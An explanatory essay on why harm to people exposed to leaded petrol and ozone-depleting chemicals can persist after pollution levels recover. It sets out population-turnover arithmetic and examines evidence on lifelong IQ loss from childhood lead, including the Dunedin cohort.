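# Permanent Harm to Exposed People After Pollution Levels Recover

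## What recovers when pollution stops, and what may not

When a government bans a pollutant, the amount of it in air, water and soil usually begins to fall, and after some decades the average health of the population can improve. But while some injuries to people exposed before the ban heal, others last for life, and a cancer may appear only decades after the exposure that caused it. There are long records of this pattern for lead, especially the lead that companies added to petrol, and for the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer and so let more ultraviolet light reach the ground.

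One of the longer records of lead exposure comes from hair. *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* (Cerling, Fernandez and Smith, 2026) reports the lead in 47 hair samples from people around Salt Lake City, Utah, dating from 1916 to 2024. The researchers looked for volunteers who could supply hair from both the present day and their own childhood, and some volunteers found their ancestors' hair in family scrapbooks, according to the University of Utah's *Banning lead in gas worked. The proof is in our hair*. The highest sample held about 100 parts of lead per million parts of hair by weight (ppm). The average fell from 60.5 ppm in the 1960s to 14.9 in the 1980s, 2.3 in the 2000s and 0.5 in 2020 to 2024, about a hundredth of the 1960s average.

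This is a small sample from an unusual place. No decade before 2020 has more than ten samples, and the volunteers came from studies of exceptionally long-lived families. The Salt Lake Valley also had two major lead smelters, active until about 1970, so some of the fall is due to their closing rather than to cleaner petrol. The paper is also inconsistent about samples from before 1970, giving a range of 28 to 100 ppm in its text but a minimum of 11.6 in its table. None of this changes the direction of the trend. Katarzyna Kordas, who took no part in the work, called the results "remarkably clear" for so small a group, in the University at Buffalo's *A century of hair clippings show lead exposure rates have plummeted* (2026). A separate comparison, *Human Exposure to Heavy Metals over the Last 100 Years*, has medians of 7.76 ppm for 28 people who lived a century ago and 0.45 for 33 people living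 now. The modern figures nearly match Utah's, but the old ones are far lower, which Utah's smelters may explain.

Lead has largely gone from Utahns' hair, but many of the people who breathed it are still alive, and Cerling and colleagues did not test how it had affected them. In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that over 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had blood lead above 5 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL) as small children, the level at which US health officials then recommended follow-up. No national blood survey existed before 1976, so the team inferred earlier levels from the consumption of leaded petrol. They estimated a total loss of 824 million IQ points and, citing earlier follow-up studies, wrote that such deficits largely persist and sometimes worsen.

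### Leaded petrol and the ozone treaty

Fuel companies added tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking. Leaded petrol first went on sale in 1923, according to McFarland and colleagues, though the UN Environment Programme's release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) dates the additive's use from 1922. An early warning came in 1924, when dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery went to hospital after convulsions and five died. Yet until the 1970s almost all petrol sold worldwide contained lead.

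In 1970, American petrol held about 2.2 grams of lead per gallon. Cerling and colleagues calculate that this came to about 960 grams per person per year. From 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. The average lead content of leaded petrol fell to about 1 gram per gallon by 1981 and below 0.1 by 1987. Poorer countries phased out leaded petrol later, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. McFarland and colleagues note that aircraft fuel in the United States still contained lead when they wrote. Lead from the old uses, usually called legacy lead, also remains in people, soil and buildings.

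Ozone in the stratosphere, the atmospheric layer above the weather, absorbs ultraviolet (UV) light, which damages DNA and can cause skin cancer. From the 1930s, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), CFCs circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades without reacting. When they reach the upper stratosphere, UV light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone repeatedly.

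Scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported in 1985 that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to control the chemicals responsible, on 16 September 1987, and every country has since ratified it. The treaty later came to cover HCFCs, which industry had adopted as substitutes for CFCs. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes the latest large extension, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, under which countries reduce their use of HFCs, another set of substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

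Since about 2000, the amount of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by roughly a third relative to levels before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The decline is slow because a ban stops new releases but does not remove the CFCs already in the air. The international assessment of 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 values by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that emissions from chemical manufacturing, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

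### Four meanings of "recovery"

All of these trends are called recovery, but the word covers at least four different things. The first is the environmental level, the amount of a pollutant, or of the radiation that does the harm, in the surroundings at a given time. The second is the body burden, the total amount of a substance in a person's body, including what has settled in bone. The third is the rate of new injuries, the number of previously unharmed people whom the pollutant harms in a given year. The fourth is the condition of the people already injured.

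After pollution stops, the environmental level, the body burden (the amount of pollutant stored in the body), the number of new cases, and the condition of people already injured may not change together. The environmental level of lead can drop within years of a ban, while the body burden falls more slowly because bone releases lead slowly. If a disease has a long latency, the time between exposure and illness, new cases can keep appearing after the environmental level has returned to normal. The condition of people already injured may not change at all. Most of the familiar statistics track the environmental level or some combination of the four.

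| Indicator | Usual unit | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in hair | ppm | Environmental level |
| Lead in blood | µg/dL | Mostly recent exposure, plus some lead coming back out of bone |
| Lead in bone | µg per gram of bone mineral | Body burden |
| Share of small children above a set blood lead level | per cent | Rate of new injuries, roughly |
| Thickness of the ozone layer | Dobson units | Environmental level, at one remove from the UV light itself |
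| New skin cancers | cases per 100,000 people per year | New diagnoses, many of them from exposure decades earlier |
| Average IQ or health of a population | points, rates | Injured and uninjured people together |
| Repeated tests of the same people | varies | Condition of people already injured |

Hair belongs in the first row because, as Cerling told the University of Utah, it "doesn't really record that internal blood concentration that your brain is seeing". Lead from the air collects on the surface of a hair and builds up the longer the hair is exposed.

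Blood lead comes closer to what the brain receives, but only for the recent past. The average among American adults fell from 13.1 µg/dL in 1976–1980 to 0.93 in 2017–2020, according to *The impact of environmental pollution and climate change on hypertension*, a position paper from the European Society of Hypertension. Someone who had 15 µg/dL at age three in 1971 and has about 1 today has recovered, judging by the blood test. But the test at fifty-eight gives almost no information about the dose at three, the age that matters most here because a young child's brain is in a developmental window, a period of growth when exposure does damage that the same exposure later would not. McFarland and colleagues note that blood lead also misses part of the cumulative dose, so their estimate of the IQ loss is probably too low.

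Lead levels in small children's blood are the best rough guide to new injuries. Nearly every American born between 1966 and 1975 had more than 5 µg/dL in early childhood, against about 1 per cent of those born between 2011 and 2015. That threshold is an administrative one, which US health officials lowered to 3.5 µg/dL in 2021, and scientists have found no safe level of lead. UNEP's figure of more than 1.2 million premature deaths prevented by the end of leaded petrol also measures new harm avoided.

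Even the level of ozone in the environment takes some care to interpret. The Dobson unit measures how much ozone lies overhead, and 100 units would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level temperature and pressure. An ozone hole is an area where the figure falls below 220, and the record low, in 1994, was 73. The size of the hole varies with the weather. In 2025 it was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica made it the seventh largest in 48 years, according to NOAA (2026), the US oceans and atmosphere agency. Neither year is much evidence by itself. The useful comparison is an estimate by Paul Newman, a long-time leader of NASA's ozone research, that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 level.

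The amount of UV light that reaches skin depends on more than ozone. *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando* (2026), a Portuguese-language account of the WMO's bulletin, puts average ozone in the northern mid-latitudes 2 per cent below its 1964–1980 level. Yearly UV doses in parts of Europe have meanwhile risen by as much as 20 per cent since 1995, mostly because there is less cloud. So people in some places can get more UV than their parents did even as the ozone layer recovers. Skin cancer is a further step removed from ozone, and epidemiologists who project it from past ozone loss count excess incidence, the new cases per year beyond those expected without the exposure.

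The average health of a population is the easiest row in the table to misread. It improves when injured people get better, but also through population turnover, when they die and people without the injury take their place. To learn how the injured themselves are doing, researchers have to find and test the same people again years later. This is slow and expensive, and few countries have done it for lead.

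### Three strengths of "permanent"

"Permanent" also has more than one meaning. In the weakest sense, an injury is permanent if it does not heal once the exposure ends. Cataracts, which UV light makes more likely, are permanent in this sense because staying out of the sun does not clear a clouded lens. They are not permanent in any stronger sense, because a surgeon can replace the lens.

In a stronger sense, an injury is permanent if no known treatment heals it. Whether an injury meets this definition can change over time as medicine changes, and it can differ between patients because some cannot get a treatment that exists. Removing a pollutant from the body also doesn't necessarily heal the injury. A drug can lower the amount of lead in the body by drawing it out of the blood, but separate trials are needed to find out whether the drug reverses any of the damage to the brain. For comparing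 cases, a useful definition of irreversible harm to a person is an injury that neither ending the exposure nor any available treatment removes within that person's life.

In the strongest sense, an injury is permanent if nothing else the person is given makes up for it. Earlier studies that McFarland and colleagues cite put the wages lost to lead in the United States at between 165 and 319 billion dollars, which a government could in principle repay. Childhood lead exposure also affects fine motor skills and the regulation of emotion, and it is much less clear how much money would make up for those effects. Compensating individuals is also difficult in practice. Lead lowers IQ by a few points on average across millions of people, but hardly anyone can prove their own loss, because nobody has a record of the score they would have had. With enough time and money, measurement can settle whether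 an injury heals, but whether a payment makes up for it depends partly on what matters in a life.

The distinction matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because people who argue about its risks often divide failures into those from which humanity could recover and those from which it could not, with human extinction as the clearest case of the second. A failure is recoverable in aggregate if society as a whole can correct course and regain its former condition. Leaded petrol nearly fits this definition: governments banned it, and the average blood lead of American adults fell by more than 90 per cent. But the correction came too late to prevent the exposure of someone who was three years old in 1971. An AI system that harmed people for some years before its developer withdrew it could also fit the definition, and in arguments about AI risk it is often unclear whether "recover" refers to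 humanity, a country, or the person who was harmed.

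## How an average recovers through deaths and births

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 50 lost 4 IQ points each to lead in childhood and the other 50 lost none, so the average loss is 2 points. Fifteen years later, 20 of the injured people have died and 20 children have been born since the lead was gone. The average loss is now 30 × 4 ÷ 100, or 1.2 points. It has fallen by two-fifths, although nobody in the town has regained any IQ points.

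This is population turnover, and the general formula is short:

M(t) = Σ N_c(t) × d_c ÷ N(t)

M(t) is the average deficit at time t. N_c(t) is the number of people from birth cohort c (everyone born in a given year or span of years) who are still alive, d_c is the deficit per person in that cohort, and N(t) is the size of the whole population. The sum runs over all cohorts. The head counts change over time, but each d_c is fixed, on the assumption that the injury never heals or worsens. M(t) still falls as people in injured cohorts die and new cohorts with little or no deficit are born.

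Births and deaths do different work here. Leaving migration aside, the average falls each year by

b × (M − d_B) + m × (d_D − M)

where b and m are the birth and death rates, d_B is the deficit of the newest cohort, and d_D is the average deficit of the people who die that year. Births lower the average whenever the newcomers have a smaller deficit than the population they join. Deaths lower it only when the people who die had a larger deficit than average. If most of them grew up before the pollution peaked, their deaths can push the average deficit up.

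Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002), in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, proved a general version. The change in any average equals the average change within the groups plus the covariance between the groups' values and their growth rates, which measures whether groups with high values are growing faster or slower than the rest. If each group's deficit never changes, the first term is zero and the average changes only through the covariance. The two terms can also have opposite signs. Between 1991 and 1997 the Dutch became less likely to die at any given age, which by itself would have cut the national death rate by 0.075 per thousand a year, but the ageing of the population added 0.087, so the national rate rose slightly.

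### American IQ in 2015 and 2030

McFarland and colleagues' estimate for 2015 and projection for 2030 show the same arithmetic for a whole country.

| | 2015 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 318.5 million | 349.6 million |
| IQ points lost to childhood lead, among people alive | 824 million | 709 million |
| Average loss per person | 2.59 | 2.03 |
| People with more than 5 µg/dL in early childhood | 170.5 million | 149.9 million |
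| Their share of the population | 53.5% | 42.9% |

Population growth alone would lower the average from 2.59 to 2.36, since 824 million lost points spread over 349.6 million people come to 2.36 each. The rest of the decline comes from a fall in the total number of lost points. In the projection, a lost point leaves the total only when the person who lost it dies or leaves the country, and deaths account for almost all of the fall.

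The step from 2.36 to 2.03 overstates the contribution of deaths to the recovery, though, because each death removes a person from the population as well as points from the total. Many of the Americans who die between 2015 and 2030 were children in the 1940s or earlier, and they had less lead in their blood than the generation after them. About half of those born in 1940–1945 were above 5 µg/dL, compared with practically everyone born in 1966–1975. Their deaths therefore change the average little, and births account for most of the recovery until 2030. Deaths will matter more from the 2040s, when people born around 1970 reach their late seventies.

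The national average does not show how much losses vary by birth cohort. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost an estimated 5.9 points each, compared with 4.8 for those born between 1961 and 1965 and 5.7 for those born between 1971 and 1975. The small group with childhood levels above 30 µg/dL lost 7.4 on average. Under the projection's assumptions, someone born in 1968 has the same loss at sixty-two as at forty-seven, while the national average loss falls by more than a fifth.

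The total number of IQ points lost to lead counts only people who are still alive, so it falls as exposed people die. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, a 2026 paper, still puts the loss among living Americans at roughly 824 million points. If the projected decline is steady, the 2026 figure is closer to 740 million.

The estimates begin with people born in 1940, so they leave out 17 million older Americans who were alive in 2015. The 2015 average still divides by everyone, which in effect gives those 17 million a loss of zero. The average loss among the people the estimates cover was 2.74. Zero is probably too low for the older group. Lee, Lee and Warren (2021), in *Childhood Lead Exposure and Cognitive Functioning Among Older Adults*, studied Americans born between 1924 and 1940, whose lead exposure came mostly from water pipes,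 and found that childhood exposure was associated with poorer cognition in old age.

The projected decline of the most exposed group also looks odd. The number of people with childhood levels above 30 µg/dL falls by about a quarter between 2015 and 2030, while the number with levels between 5 and 10 µg/dL falls by 2 per cent. Around three-fifths of the first group were born between 1966 and 1975 and will be only 55 to 64 in 2030, an age most people reach. The paper does not explain the difference, which may come from the way the team merged single birth years into five-year age bands. If the most injured group shrinks more slowly than projected, the true 2030 average will be somewhat above 2.03.

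### How the team got these numbers

The team used results for 11,616 children under five from the national blood surveys, which start in 1976. They sorted the children into seven bands of blood lead. For each band, they fitted a curve relating the share of children in it to the country's consumption of leaded petrol between 1976 and 1993. They then used the curves and the petrol figures for 1940 to 1975 to estimate the shares for those years.

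The curve for children below 5 µg/dL fits well, accounting for 93 per cent of the variation. But the cohorts with the largest losses, those born from 1966 to 1975, all fall in years without a survey, so the finding that 100 per cent of them exceeded 5 µg/dL comes from the curve. It is plausible, because the survey years just afterwards give 99 per cent. McFarland and colleagues also fitted the curves to a period when petrol lead was falling and applied them to decades when it was rising. They cite evidence from several countries that blood lead rose with petrol lead about as much as it later fell. They concede that the method misses lead paint and pipes, which cluster in particular communities, and that lead already in city soil may have changed the relationship from decade to decade.

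A national average also hides differences between groups. In 1976–1980, white children aged three to five averaged 14.9 µg/dL and Black children 20.8. The surveys also do not represent immigrants who arrived after the age of four. The team thinks this matters little, since about 10 per cent of foreign-born children in the 1990s were above 10 µg/dL, close to the 9 per cent they estimate for Americans born in 1990.

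To turn blood lead into IQ, the team took the midpoint of each band and applied the loss per µg/dL from a pooled analysis of seven studies that had followed children from early life. Claire Ernhart, who had been one of the investigators, argued in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006) that the analysis controlled poorly for parents' intelligence and the quality of the home, which affect a child's IQ and are correlated with lead. She also objected that the analysts had relied on blood lead at about the age of the IQ test because it had the strongest association with IQ. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues confirmed this reason in their reply, *Lead and IQ in Children* (2006), but said that the investigators had agreed on the rule in advance to limit the number of analyses, and that several other studies also found later or lifetime levels to be better predictors than early ones.

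Agreeing on the rule in advance does not remove the problem, since a rule that picks the strongest association will tend to pick an overestimate. McFarland and colleagues also applied a loss rate derived from blood lead at school age to blood lead in the first years of life, when levels are usually higher, and this probably inflates the loss. They worry that blood tests miss part of the cumulative dose, which would lead them to underestimate the loss. It is hard to say which error is larger.

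An error in the loss rate affects the estimated recovery less than the estimated loss. If each child lost half as much to lead as the pooled studies imply, the average loss would still fall by 22 per cent, from 1.3 to 1.0.

The result is much more sensitive to the assumption that the deficits last for life. Duke University's *Lead Exposure in Last Century Shrank IQ Scores of Half of Americans* calls the deficits a "likely lifelong burden", and the team had follow-up studies of exposed children to support this. If the deficits instead faded by 1 per cent a year, the average deficit in 2030 would be about 1.7 points. If they widened by 1 per cent a year, the extra loss would offset the reduction from deaths, and the total would still be about 824 million points in 2030.

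### If lead shortens lives

When the team projected a cohort forward, they kept the share of its members in each blood lead band constant as the cohort aged. In the projection, a person who had 30 µg/dL at age two therefore dies at the same rate as someone of the same age who had 3 µg/dL. If lead kills people early, the average recovers faster than projected, because the people with the largest deficits die sooner. In the town of 100, if 30 of the injured had died in those fifteen years instead of 20, the average loss would have been 0.9 points instead of 1.2.

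Studies disagree about the size of this effect. *Toxified to the Bone* links US death records to the 1940 census and finds that men from cities with lead water pipes died younger, and that their city of birth mattered far more than where they lived later. An earlier version of the paper put the difference at 2.7 months for cohorts exposed throughout childhood, which would hardly change the 2030 average.

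Studies of adults have found much larger differences. According to the review *Cadmium and Lead Exposure, Nephrotoxicity, and Mortality*, Americans with blood lead between 1.0 and 6.7 µg/dL around 1990 went on to have 1.37 times the death rate from all causes, but their lead was measured in adulthood, not childhood. *Blood Lead Levels and Death from All Causes, Cardiovascular Disease, and Cancer*, which used the same national survey, warned that lead might be a proxy for something else, such as poverty, and called any extension of its result to cumulative exposure speculative. The direction of the projection's error is therefore fairly clear, but its size remains unclear.

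### The same method applied to mental illness

The team later applied the same method to mental illness. In *Contribution of childhood lead exposure to psychopathology in the US population*, McFarland, Reuben and Hauer (2025) kept the estimates of childhood blood lead but replaced the IQ curve with published associations between lead and psychiatric symptoms. McFarland told Duke Today that this was "the exact approach" of the IQ work (*20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health*).

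The study's main measure is a score for a person's general liability to mental disorder, scaled like IQ with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The study estimates that by 2015 leaded petrol had added 602 million points to Americans' scores, or 1.9 per person, which shifts the average by 0.13 standard deviations and corresponds to 151 million extra mental disorders. The effect was strongest for people born from 1966 to 1986. Reuben compared it, for most people, to a "low-grade fever".

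One person can have several disorders, so the figure of 151 million disorders does not mean that 151 million people became ill. The conversion from points to disorders is also somewhat unclear. Psychiatric News' *Study Calculates Huge Mental Health Cost of Leaded Gasoline* (2024) explains that every three points above a certain threshold make one new diagnosis, but 602 divided by 151 is about four points per diagnosis. Perhaps the points below the threshold account for the difference. A larger discrepancy is that the same paper reports increases of 0.64 standard deviations in symptoms of anxiety and depression and 0.42 in symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Those increases are three to five times as large as the one in general liability, which is supposed to summarize the risk of all such disorders. The result seems to depend a good deal on which earlier association is used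 in the calculation.

Those associations are imprecise. *Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With Adult Personality Traits* reports on 579 people who had their blood lead measured at age eleven and their mental health assessed at thirty-eight. Each additional 5 µg/dL was associated with a 1.49-point increase in general liability to mental disorder, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.22 to 2.77. McFarland and colleagues state that their total holds only if the published associations are causal. They also did not observe the national rise in disorders directly, but estimated it by applying earlier findings to a model of the whole country, as Popular Science explains in *Childhood leaded gasoline exposure damaged Americans’ mental health*. If the estimate is right, this average will also improve as people die and others are born, but slowly, since the youngest of the worst-affected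 cohorts were still in their twenties in 2015.

### Telling turnover from healing

National averages mix healing with turnover. In 1965 the sociologist Norman Ryder distinguished between following a single cohort as it ages and comparing successive cohorts at the same age. This distinction, which Fosse (2023) sets out formally in *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, helps to separate healing from turnover. Forty-five-year-olds in 2030 will have lost fewer IQ points to lead than forty-five-year-olds in 2015 did, but this is turnover, because the first group was born in 1985 and the second in 1970. To look for healing, one has to compare the 1970 cohort at forty-five with the same cohort at sixty.

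Even that comparison needs care, because people change between forty-five and sixty whether or not they breathed lead, and the world around them changes too. Fosse explains that the calendar year is the birth year plus age, so no amount of survey data can fully separate the effects of the three without an outside assumption. A practical way around this is to compare heavily and lightly exposed members of the same cohort at both ages. If the gap between them narrows, the injury may be healing, and if it stays the same, the injury is lasting.

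A narrowing gap can still mislead if researchers draw a fresh sample each time. If the worst-affected members of the cohort die early, the survivors at sixty will have a smaller average deficit than the cohort had at forty-five, because deaths have changed who is in the cohort. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the same people twice and leaving out the first scores of anyone who died before the second test.

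Such studies tend to be small. *Low-level environmental lead exposure in childhood and adult intellectual function* (Mazumdar, Bellinger and colleagues, 2011) reports adult IQ tests for only 43 of a group of Boston children whose lead levels researchers had recorded from birth. With 43 people, the average IQ has a standard error of about 2.3 points, nearly as large as the estimated loss per American. Testing the same people twice reduces the error somewhat, but a group that size could easily recover a point or two without researchers being able to detect it.

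## Lasting effects of childhood lead on the brain

The projections for 2030 assume that children never regain the IQ points they lose to lead. The way lead acts on a growing brain gives some reason to expect this. The best direct test of the assumption comes from a group of New Zealanders whom researchers have assessed repeatedly from early childhood to age 45.

### How lead disturbs a growing brain

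A lead ion carries the same electric charge as a calcium ion and is only slightly larger, so proteins that transport calcium or respond to it often bind lead instead. Lead passes from the gut into the blood partly through the routes that absorb calcium and iron. Small children need a lot of both, and they absorb a larger share of the lead they swallow than adults do. The tightly sealed lining of the brain's blood vessels keeps out most poisons, but calcium has to cross it, and lead crosses the same way.

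When an impulse reaches the end of a neuron, calcium flows in and makes the cell release a chemical messenger into the synapse, the narrow gap before the next neuron. Lead blocks some of the channels that admit calcium, so each impulse releases less of the messenger. Lead inside the cell can also trigger a release without an impulse. The next neuron therefore receives a weaker signal and more noise.

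Lead also interferes with the receiving neuron. The neuron's NMDA receptors admit calcium mainly when both neurons are active at once, and the calcium prompts the cell to strengthen the connection. Lead blocks these receptors. It also activates protein kinase C, an enzyme that normally responds to calcium. Markovac and Goldstein reported in 1988 that picomolar concentrations of lead (trillionths of a mole per litre) are enough to do this.

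A young child's brain makes far more synapses than it will keep, then over several years strengthens the ones that carry well-timed signals and prunes many of the rest. If lead weakens the signals during this period, the brain may keep the wrong connections and discard useful ones. The channels and receptors can work normally again once the lead is gone, but the brain does not repeat the selection. The same exposure can therefore do lasting damage within this developmental window and less after it.

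Most of this account is based on experiments with cells and animals. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* that the mechanisms "have not been fully elucidated" and that nobody could yet tie a specific mechanism to the IQ losses they had measured.

It is also uncertain when children are most vulnerable to lead. Hornung, Lanphear and Dietrich (2009) noted in *Age of Greatest Susceptibility to Childhood Lead Exposure* that blood lead at five to seven appeared to be more strongly associated with IQ than blood lead at about two, when levels usually peak and researchers often assume children are most vulnerable. The effects at the two ages are hard to separate because a child with a high level at two usually still has a high one at six. In the 2005 analysis, lead in the umbilical cord at birth was also associated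 with lower IQ, but not after the team adjusted for the child's lead level at the time of the IQ test.

### The curve for children's IQ

The 2005 analysis is the source of the loss rate behind the national estimates. It combined records of 1,333 children from Boston, Cincinnati, Cleveland, Rochester, Mexico City, Port Pirie in Australia and Yugoslavia, whom researchers had followed from birth or infancy until they were five to ten years old. The team adjusted for the study site, the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight and a score for how much stimulation the home provided. The curve that fitted best was logarithmic. If one child has blood lead a and an otherwise similar child has a higher level b, the expected difference in their IQs is

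2.70 × ln(b ÷ a)

Each doubling of blood lead lowers IQ by about 1.9 points (2.70 × ln 2), whether the rise is from 5 to 10 µg/dL or from 15 to 30. The loss per µg/dL is therefore much greater at lower levels.

| Rise in blood lead (µg/dL) | IQ points lost | Points lost per µg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 | 0.51 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

In 1985 US health officials defined undue exposure as 25 µg/dL or more. On this curve, a child with 24 µg/dL would have scored about 6.2 points lower than a similar child with 2.4 µg/dL. Much of the loss in that generation thus happened at levels officials considered acceptable.

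Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2019) later reported in *Erratum* that they had used scores from only the performance part of the IQ test for the Boston children, instead of the full-scale IQ. They also corrected the Boston blood lead figures. As a rough check in the original paper, the team had left out each of the seven groups in turn, and the slope stayed between 2.36 and 2.94. One of those runs excluded Boston and therefore all the faulty data, so the errors cannot have changed the slope much.

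The evidence for the steep part of the curve is weaker. Only 103 of the children had never exceeded 7.5 µg/dL, and 69 of them came from Rochester. Among the 103, each extra microgram was associated with a loss of 2.94 points, compared with 0.16 among the rest, but the confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.71 to 5.16. When the team divided the children at 10 µg/dL instead, the difference between the slopes was not statistically significant. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, a 2005 review, provides some independent support. It describes a study of over 4,000 children in which reading scores also fell more per microgram at lower levels.

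A newer analysis found a similar average effect but wide variation between studies. In *Quantifying uncertainty*, Sell, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) pooled twelve studies published since 2005 and estimated a loss of 2.45 points per log unit by a conventional method and 2.28 by a Bayesian one, or about 1.7 and 1.6 points per doubling. Their prediction interval for a further study runs from a loss of 6.5 points per log unit to a gain of 1.5. Studies with larger uncertainty tended to report larger effects, which the team suggests could be a sign of publication bias, the tendency of weak or null results to stay unpublished. A quick search in September 2026 found no further qualifying studies published after July 2023.

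Two of the twelve studies, in Canada and northern Italy, found no effect among children whose blood lead was around 1 µg/dL, where a logarithmic curve should be steepest. Sell and colleagues attribute this to the children's narrow range of exposure, which makes an effect hard to detect. This plausibly explains the Italian result, which has wide uncertainty, but not the Canadian one. The Canadian study's standard error in the meta-analysis is only 0.06 points, less than a tenth of the Italian study's, although the two had about the same number of children. The Canadian result may have been on a different scale from the others. The loss below 2 µg/dL is much less certain than the loss between 5 and 20 µg/dL, the range that matters more for people who grew up with leaded petrol.

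All of these studies tested children. Sell and colleagues describe the losses as irreversible in their introduction, but they cannot tell from their data whether the losses last into adulthood.

### The Dunedin children at 38

The Dunedin Study has followed 1,037 people born in and around the New Zealand city of Dunedin between April 1972 and March 1973. At age eleven, 579 of them had their blood tested for lead. Their levels averaged 11 µg/dL and ranged from 4 to 31, and 94 per cent of those still in the study in middle age had tested above 5 µg/dL as children. New Zealand was late to remove lead from petrol, beginning in the late 1980s and finishing in 1996.

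In Dunedin, New Zealand, the children of professionals had about as much lead in their blood as the children of labourers. The correlation between blood lead and the family's social class was −0.01. This is probably because most of the lead in New Zealand cities came from car exhaust, and families of every class breathed the same air. In American cities, lead has tended to concentrate in poor districts and near industrial sites, so children with high blood lead were also more likely to have other disadvantages that lower IQ, and researchers have to separate the effects statistically. Class differences cannot produce a false association between lead and IQ in Dunedin, because class and lead were unrelated there.

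Something other than class, such as living beside a busy road, could still have raised a child's lead and harmed the child in another way. The researchers also adjusted for the mother's IQ and, in a further check, for smoking during pregnancy and birth weight, and the results hardly changed. The children who gave no blood had childhood IQs about two points lower than those who did, and more often lived outside the city.

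*Association of Childhood Blood Lead Levels With Cognitive Function and Socioeconomic Status* (Reuben, Caspi and colleagues, 2017) compared children's blood lead at age 11 with their cognitive test results at age 38. After adjustment for childhood IQ, the mother's IQ and social class, each additional 5 µg/dL of blood lead was associated with an adult IQ 1.61 points lower (95 per cent confidence interval 0.74 to 2.48). The deficit was clearest in perceptual reasoning and working memory, and was not statistically significant in verbal comprehension or processing speed.

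Children with more lead in their blood also tended to have lower-status jobs as adults. The researchers scored each person's occupation from 10 to 90 according to its typical education and income. Each additional 5 µg/dL of lead was associated with a score 1.79 points lower on average, about an eighth of the difference between a personal assistant (44) and a database administrator (59). The fall in IQ accounted for about 40 per cent of this association. The rest could come from effects of lead that an IQ test does not measure, or from causes other than lead.

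### The same people at 45

The team tested the group again at 45 and scanned their brains. Reuben, Elliott and colleagues (*Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With MRI Measurements of Structural Brain Integrity*, 2020) studied the 564 people who had given blood at eleven and were still alive. Each additional 5 µg/dL of childhood blood lead was associated with an IQ 2.07 points lower at 45, after adjustment for the mother's IQ and social class. When the team also adjusted for childhood IQ, as they had at 38, the difference was 1.97 points.

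Comparing the two rounds can show whether exposed people healed or the makeup of the population changed. The table divides the group at a blood lead level of 10 µg/dL, the threshold US health officials adopted in 1991.

| Average change in IQ since ages 7 to 9 | At 38 | At 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Blood lead above 10 µg/dL at eleven | −1.68 | −2.62 |
| Blood lead of 10 µg/dL or less | +1.22 | +1.05 |
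| Gap between the groups | 2.90 | 3.67 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap | 1.20 to 4.61 | 2.03 to 5.31 |

The scores are relative to the rest of the cohort, so a fall means that a person did worse than before compared with others of the same age. The gap did not narrow between ages 38 and 45. It may have widened, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the increase could be chance. Deaths do not explain the result, since all but one of the 565 people with childhood blood tests who were alive at 38 were also alive at 45. Few people dropped out, and *Early-life blood pressure and midlife brain and cognitive health*, a 2026 paper on the same cohort, reports that 94 per cent of surviving members took part at 45.

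In the Dunedin study, blood lead at eleven had almost no correlation (−0.03) with IQ at seven and nine, although the pooled analysis found that lead had already lowered IQ at those ages. The correlation corresponds to a loss of about half a point per 5 µg/dL, while the pooled curve predicts a loss of about 1.2 points for the same increase at Dunedin's average level. With 563 children, this difference could easily be chance. Several more years of leaded air may also have done damage after the early tests, or the injury may show up more clearly on adult tests. Either way, the Dunedin results are good evidence against recovery by 45, but they do not show an early loss that then stayed the same size.

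### What the scans found

In the scans, each additional 5 µg/dL of lead in childhood blood was associated with 1.19 square centimetres less surface area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and 0.10 cubic centimetres less volume in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. These differences are small, about 0.6 and 1.2 per cent of the averages. The bundles of fibres that connect brain regions also seemed slightly less intact, and an algorithm that estimates age from a brain scan gave an age 0.77 years higher. Lead was not associated with the thickness of the cortex or the volume of white matter hyperintensities, bright spots on a scan that indicate damaged white matter.

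Reuben and colleagues warned that some of these findings may be due to chance, because they made many comparisons and did not correct the six main ones for this. Of the four differences they reported, only the one in the hippocampus (P = 0.006) would pass a simple correction for six tests, which requires a P value below about 0.008. The other three had P values between 0.04 and 0.05. The team registered its analysis plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they chose the outcomes after seeing the results. Most of the 360 regions of the cortex also had a smaller surface area in people with more lead, but the difference was not significant in any single region after correction, and neighbouring regions are too alike to count as independent evidence.

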